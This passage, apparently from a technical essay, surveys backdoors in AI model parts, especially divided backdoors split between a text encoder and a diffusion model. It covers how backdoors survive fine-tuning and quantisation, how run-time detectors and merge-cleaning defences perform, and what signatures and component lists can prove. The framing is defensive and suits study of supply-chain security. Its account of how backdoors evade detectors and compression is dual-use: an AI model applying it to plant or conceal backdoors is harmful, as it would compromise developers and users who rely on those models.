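Fine-tuning nearly removed four of the backdoors and had no effect on the fifth. Its effect also depends on the model, since ROME still succeeded 69.4% of the time after fine-tuning on the smaller GPT2-XL. A buyer who doesn't know which backdoor a model contains therefore can't know whether fine-tuning has removed it. Merging looks more promising, but it requires a clean model that is compatible with the suspect one.

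None of these experiments used a divided backdoor, and Jiang's group did not test whether theirs survives fine-tuning or compression. Either result is plausible. Clean training data contain no triggered prompts, so fine-tuning on them may do little to remove the altered diffusion model's response to the unusual embedding. Makers of generators also often leave the text encoder unchanged, so its half of the backdoor would survive intact. But a divided backdoor works only if both halves do. If the encoder still produced the right embedding for 90% of triggered prompts, and the diffusion model still responded to 90% of those embeddings, the overall rate would be 81%.

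Compression makes two kinds of change. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The 2026 study of the semantic backdoor includes a test of how much a buyer would have to remove from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Share of weights pruned | Attack success rate | FID, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 |

Pruning half the weights disabled the backdoor but made the ordinary pictures much worse. A buyer would be unlikely to prune that heavily unless they already knew something was wrong.

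Quantisation, which is much more common, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values: 256 with 8 bits, or 16 with 4 bits. If the weights in a layer range from −1.27 to 1.27, a typical 8-bit method rounds 0.1234 to 0.12 and a 4-bit method rounds it to about 0.18.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tried this on two image classifiers with a simple backdoor. With 8 bits, the attack success rates stayed at 99.8% and 99.4%. With 4 bits, compression damaged the first classifier far more than its backdoor. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, while the attack success rate fell only to 91.0%. The attack success rate on the second classifier was 99.3%.

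They also ran five detectors on each classifier. The detectors flagged a backdoor in 2 of 10 tests before compression and in none after 8-bit compression. This drop is limited evidence, because both detections came from Neural Cleanse, and the other four detectors had found nothing even before compression. Neural Cleanse looks for a category that the classifier will choose after unusually small changes to a picture. After 8-bit compression of one classifier, it calculated the same value, 27.9, for every category. The search had probably failed, so the result is little evidence about the backdoor itself. Pandey and Ye's advice to run the detectors before compressing a model is still sensible.

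Compression can also activate a backdoor that was dormant in the original model, according to earlier work cited by Pandey and Ye. It makes inspection harder too, because an inspector who compares a compressed copy with the original can no longer expect every difference to be 0.

Being able to change weights should help a buyer who suspects an encoder, because they can replace it or merge it with a clean one. The benefit is uncertain for a buyer who suspects nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning might remove the backdoor, but ordinary compression will probably leave it in place while spoiling the best comparison for detecting it. A chip has the advantage of staying the same after inspection.

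### What the attacker knows

Split manufacturing protects a chip by hiding part of the wiring from the first foundry. Without it, the foundry has the whole layout, and it commonly runs the production tests too, as Jain and colleagues note in *TAAL* (2019). A dishonest employee could then find out which inputs the tester will use and choose a trigger that avoids them.

Makers of model parts seldom lack this kind of information. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, study how its encoder connects to its diffusion model, and test an altered part with clean versions of the other parts before publishing it. In the attack that Jiang's group describe, one provider prepares both halves, so it has nothing to guess. Openness helps this attacker, and splitting a public generator between suppliers can't hide a design that everyone already has.

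However, secrecy protects less against divided Trojans than this contrast suggests, because suppliers of complete dies already know their own circuits. Another form of secrecy is to make a chip work correctly only with a hidden key. *TAAL* describes how a foundry could defeat this by adding a Trojan that leaks the key, and the simplest version requires no knowledge of the rest of the circuit.

Some AI companies could still benefit from withholding information. Suppose a company combines a public text encoder with a diffusion model it trained itself and never released. The encoder's supplier could not prepare a matching diffusion model without access to the company's training or files, though it could still plant a backdoor that works through the encoder alone. The protection comes from the company's control of the diffusion model, not from hiding how the encoder works, and it disappears if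 the company later replaces its diffusion model with a customised version from outside.

Secrecy would also deprive the defender of a clean copy. Stable Diffusion's original encoder and diffusion model are public, so any user can compare a customised version with them or swap an original back in. The buyer of a commercial die usually has neither a clean copy nor the layout, because the vendor keeps the design secret from customers as well as from attackers.

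## Checking the assembled system and the origin of its parts

A buyer who has neither a die's layout nor a clean copy of a model can still test the finished product. Once a developer joins both halves of a divided backdoor, a prompt containing the trigger produces the attacker's picture. But the test reveals the backdoor only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

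Some divided backdoors, such as TrojanMerge and Jiang's biased pictures of doctors, don't need a rare prompt. Similarly, a tester who loaded both LoRango adapters would see the unwanted result almost immediately. A short test of the assembled system is very effective against backdoors like these, provided the tester recognises the result as wrong. If the trigger is rare, assembling the parts makes detection possible but still unlikely.

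### Fifty parts, 600 pairs

If a website hosts 20 text encoders and 30 compatible diffusion models, checking every file separately takes 50 tests, and checking every pair takes 20 × 30 = 600. If each user also adds one of ten adapters, there are 6,000 combinations to check. If users can load any selection of the ten, there are 600 × 2^10 = 614,400. At one hour per test, a single machine would need about two days for the 50 files, 25 days for the 600 pairs and more than eight months for the 6,000 combinations.

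Testing a random sample of pairs doesn't help much. If one encoder and one diffusion model contain matching halves of a backdoor, only one of the 600 pairs has a working backdoor, and a sample of 60 has a 10% chance of including it. The website could instead run 50 tests, one for each file with a trusted partner, but a divided backdoor is designed to pass them.

A developer has a much easier job, because a product normally uses one combination of parts and only that one needs testing. The test should use the exact files that the product will run, with any adapters and compression applied. If the developer later replaces a part, the old result no longer covers the product.

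### Watching the generator while it runs

A run-time detector checks each prompt as a user submits it, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. T2IShield and UFID can work this way, and researchers have since proposed several others. These detectors examine the assembled generator, where a divided backdoor should look much like any other backdoor.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe a detector called SET, which disturbs the generator slightly and measures its reaction. For each area of the picture, a diffusion model converts the attention scores of the prompt's pieces into shares that add up to 1. If "fox" scores 2 and "tree" scores 1, the shares are 73% and 27%. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ. With λ = 0.2, the shares become 55% and 45%, and with λ = 7, "fox" gets almost everything. SET then calculates

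shift = mean squared difference between the disturbed and normal attention outputs

for several values of λ, at several steps and in several layers. It learns the usual pattern of shifts from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt that falls too far outside it.

Across five backdoors, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1%, where 50% is guessing. The next best, at 86.0%, was a method from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which follows changes in attention during generation. The difference was largest for a backdoor triggered by sentence structure instead of a particular word. SET scored 92.9% on it, compared with 54.9% for NaviT2I, the 2025 detector that looks for unusual neuron activity.

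However, SET's results depend heavily on its settings. With 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, its average AUROC fell to 61.8%, and with 1,200 it fell to 44.5%, which is worse than guessing. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts for finding the right setting, so the 95.1% is probably optimistic.

Two other detectors look for abnormal changes from one generation step to the next. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, compare successive estimates of the noise in the picture:

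change at step t = mean squared difference between the noise estimates at steps t and t − 1

Their detector, TNC-Detect, flags a prompt if the change at any checked step exceeds the average for clean prompts plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple varies from step to step. An outside auditor can run this check on logs of the noise estimates without seeing the weights, which a company may want to keep secret.

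The newest of these detectors, NDDL, comes from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. It combines measurements of attention, the unfinished picture and the estimated noise. A small model learns from clean prompts how these measurements normally change, and NDDL flags a prompt when the real changes differ too much from the predicted ones. On one backdoor, NDDL was 99% accurate with all three measurements but only 59% to 64% accurate with any one of them alone.

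NDDL can also look for the trigger by replacing one word at a time with a neutral one and checking whether the output becomes more normal. It identified the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was one token, and in 89.2% when it was a sentence. A developer could then replace each part of the system in turn and try the same trigger, to learn which parts the backdoor depends on.

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor detector that needs only the prompts and the pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a second model lists those in the picture. If someone asks for a red fox beside a fallen tree and gets a cat beside a fallen tree, the fox is missing and the cat is unexpected. The detector then removes correctly drawn objects, such as the tree, from the prompt and generates more pictures. If the cat keeps appearing, it flags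 the prompt. Without this repetition, the detector wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts.

| Detector | Access it needs | Average result | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET | Model internals | 84.8% accuracy | 64.9% for a sentence-structure trigger, 65.1% for one object-replacement backdoor |
| TNC-Detect | Noise logs | 86.1% accuracy | 74.4% for the same object-replacement backdoor |
| NDDL | Model internals | 98.1% accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91.2% in a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
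| BlackMirror | Prompts and pictures | Finds 95.4% of triggered prompts, wrongly flags 15.1% of clean ones | Wrongly flags about 28% of clean prompts in two of eight tests |

These averages are a poor basis for ranking the detectors because the tests differ. NaviT2I's accuracy on the object-replacement backdoor in the table was 61% in the SET study, 63% in the TNC-Detect study and 95% in the NDDL study. T2IShield also did much better in the NDDL study than in the other two. The NDDL test may have been easier, which would have raised NDDL's own accuracy too.

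None of the main tests in these papers includes a divided backdoor. The closest comparison is between backdoors that change an image's style. T2IShield and UFID had F1 scores of only 14% to 17% on Jiang's Van Gogh backdoor, while BlackMirror scored 86% and 91% on two undivided style backdoors. But half of BlackMirror's test prompts contained the trigger, compared with 60 of 3,000 in Jiang's test. With the same error rates on Jiang's mixture, BlackMirror would find nearly all 60 triggered prompts but also raise about 590 to 820 false alarms, reducing its F1 score to 12% to 17%. BlackMirror may therefore be no better than the two older detectors for a service that seldom receives a triggered prompt.

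Biased pictures could be even harder to detect. BlackMirror checks for unexpected objects, patches and styles, but a picture of a white doctor is a correct response to a request for a doctor.

SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL can also miss backdoors that need no trigger. They build a baseline of normal behavior by running clean prompts through the generator under inspection. If that generator already contains both LoRango adapters, nearly every picture in the baseline shows the attacker's result, so the detectors could learn to treat it as normal. A baseline from a generator without the adapters might avoid this, but the adapters' legitimate effects would then look unusual too.

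A defender can also try to disable the trigger without detecting it. *PEPPER* (2025) rewrites each prompt into a longer, differently worded one that should produce a similar picture. Replacing words with simple synonyms was not enough, because backdoors often respond to those too. Rewriting could stop a divided backdoor at the text encoder, before it produces the unusual embedding. It wouldn't stop LoRango, and it might not help if the trigger is an idea that the new prompt has to keep, such as "doctor".

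### Cleaning a merged model

Model merging leaves no separate parts to watch, so some defences change the merged weights instead. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, propose subtracting a backdoor. The defender deliberately creates a simple, known backdoor, calculates how it changed the weights, and removes a multiple of that change from the merged model:

cleaned = merged − λ × (backdoored − clean)

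The researchers expect this to weaken unknown backdoors because different backdoors appear to change the weights in partly similar ways. They merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones and tried two versions of the defence. On one dataset, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 65% with one version and 67% with the other, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than half a percentage point. Against a stronger attack on the same dataset, the success rate stayed above 99.8%.

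Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, add a corrective model instead. They train it on 10,000 ordinary images, together with disturbances meant to imitate the effect of an unknown trigger, and then blend it with the suspect model:

cleaned = base + (1 − α) × merged change + α × corrective change

With α = 0.5, each contributes half. The researchers call the method feature-path minimisation because they train the corrective model to suppress backdoors at many points along the path between the two models, not just at one value of α. They compared it with subtraction on classifiers merged from six models, one of which was backdoored:

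| Attack | Defence | Average accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | None | 63.6% | 98.4% |
| BadMerging | Backdoor subtraction | 42.9% | 64.2% |
| BadMerging | Feature-path minimisation | 58.7% | 0.5% |
| LoBAM | None | 58.4% | 86.1% |
| LoBAM | Backdoor subtraction | 38.8% | 8.6% |
| LoBAM | Feature-path minimisation | 54.5% | 3.8% |

Subtraction did far more damage here than in the test by Pawlak's group. That test merged models trained for the same task, whereas Zhu's group merged models for six different tasks and chose to subtract fairly heavily. A defender can subtract less to preserve accuracy, but then more of the backdoor is likely to remain.

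Feature-path minimisation lowered accuracy by about five points on average, but the loss varied widely between tasks. In the BadMerging test, accuracy hardly changed on everyday objects, but it fell from 62% to 46% on satellite photographs and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs. Merging had already lowered traffic-sign accuracy by more, from 94% for the separate model to 43%. A developer who needs reliable sign recognition would do better to keep that model separate, which also prevents attacks that depend on merging.

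Zhu and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and the attack success rate rose only to 2.4%. In another test, two of the six models contained backdoors, and the defence reduced the success rates of both to about chance. But each of these backdoors was complete in itself, and neither paper tests its defence on MergeBackdoor or another divided backdoor. Feature-path minimisation seems the more promising of the two defences, because a defender would apply it after merging, when the backdoor is active, and it does not assume that the unknown backdoor resembles a known one.

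### Two download pages, one author

These tests can miss a backdoor, so a buyer also has reason to ask who made each part. Every published divided backdoor depends on one attacker preparing matching parts. Using parts from two suppliers who have never cooperated would therefore be strong protection against these attacks.

Two separate download pages are much weaker evidence that the parts have independent origins. One person can publish an encoder under one name and a diffusion model under another, then recommend the pair under a third. The original maker's name is not enough either if others have handled the file since, as with the compressed copies of the FLUX.2 klein encoder. A site that repackages both encoders and diffusion models has access to both parts, much like a foundry that makes two companies' chiplets.

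The important kind of independence is between the people who could have changed the weights. A developer can check for it by tracing each file back to its original and finding out who trained, merged, compressed or repackaged it. Two unchanged originals from one well-known company may be safer than two customised files from accounts with no history, even though the customised pair looks more diverse.

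### What a signature proves

A digital signature can make part of this history reliable. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and signs it with a secret key. A user's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hashes will almost certainly differ and the check will fail.

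A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. A user who knows whose key it is can also identify the publisher. This protects against a website or repackager that swaps an altered encoder for the original, but not against a publisher who altered the encoder before signing it. In Jiang's attack, the malicious provider could sign both halves, and both signatures would be valid. The provider could also use two keys, so signatures from different keys don't prove there are two suppliers.

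Ordinary changes such as compression also interrupt the chain. Alibaba's signature on an encoder would not match a compressed copy. Whoever compressed the encoder could sign the new file and name the original, but the user would have to trust that statement or repeat the compression and compare the results.

A component list, often called a bill of materials, records what a system contains. For an image generator, a useful list would give the version and hash of the encoder, diffusion model, autoencoder and adapters, along with the models each came from. It could show that two apparently unrelated parts passed through the same company. If someone later finds half of a backdoor in an encoder, other developers can search their lists for its hash and replace the file. But a list can be wrong or incomplete, and a supplier who hides a backdoor is unlikely to disclose it.

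In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four other countries advised organisations to use signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of AI components. That same month, SPDX, a widely used standard for software component lists, added a section for AI models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first full version of its model-signing tool, and NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue that year. These measures make it easier to check where a model came from, but they don't certify that its weights are free of backdoors.

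Chips need a different method because a die has no file to hash. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, use small manufacturing variations that give each chiplet a signature that is hard to copy. The authentication works in three stages:

1. Each chiplet converts its signature into a hash, which conceals the original.
2. Several chiplets supplied by the company that assembles the package check one another, then jointly check the chiplets from outside vendors. No single chiplet makes the decision.
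3. If a chiplet fails, other checkers test it again over different wiring. A failure on every route points to the chiplet, while a failure on only one suggests a faulty connection.

The method can expose a counterfeit or substituted chiplet. It added as little as 0.48% to the chip area and took less than a millionth of a second. Tashdid and colleagues state that it does not detect Trojans inside chiplets, which would require separate tests. A chiplet containing half a Trojan designed in by its own vendor would pass, because the chiplet is genuine.

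| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two download pages | Two places to get the files | Whether one person made both |
| Signed model | Who signed the file, and that it has not changed since | Whether the signer altered it first |
| Component list | Which parts the supplier declares, and where they came from | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Authenticated chiplet | That it is the expected physical chiplet | Whether its design contains a Trojan |

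### Replacing one part

Origin checks are most useful when they lead to a part that the buyer can trust. Replacing one altered part with a clean copy disables a divided backdoor, as the clean encoder did in Jiang's test. The buyer doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, or find the other half of the backdoor.

The text encoder is often the easiest part to replace, because many makers of image generators use a public encoder unchanged. If a generator is supposed to contain the original Qwen3-VL, a developer can download that model from Alibaba, check its hash, and use it in place of the supplied encoder. The pictures should stay the same, and a large change would suggest that the supplied encoder was not the original.

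When a developer replaces a retrained part with the original, the system loses what the retraining added, such as an encoder's ability to understand anime prompts. Wang and colleagues make the same point about replacing a whole compromised model, and propose repairing it instead. Their method starts from a single prompt that TNC-Detect has flagged and retrains the model mainly at the steps where the generation looked abnormal. Across four undivided backdoors, it reduced the average attack success rate from 85% to 1.5% with little change in the quality of ordinary pictures. The repair requires a triggered prompt, so it can't begin until someone has set off the backdoor.

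Replacing one part can also fail to remove the threat. A clean encoder doesn't remove a backdoor contained entirely in the diffusion model, and a replacement encoder from the same attacker may contain the same half of a divided backdoor. When the effects of several altered parts add up, as with the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3, replacing one with a clean copy may only weaken the attack. A developer who can't tell which kind of backdoor to expect would have to replace every part that lacks a trustworthy history.

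Nobody can remove one contributor's weights from a finished merged model. A developer who has kept the original models can merge them again, either leaving out the suspect one or replacing it with a clean model for the same task. Someone who downloaded only the merged file can't do this, and would need a component list even to learn which models went into it.
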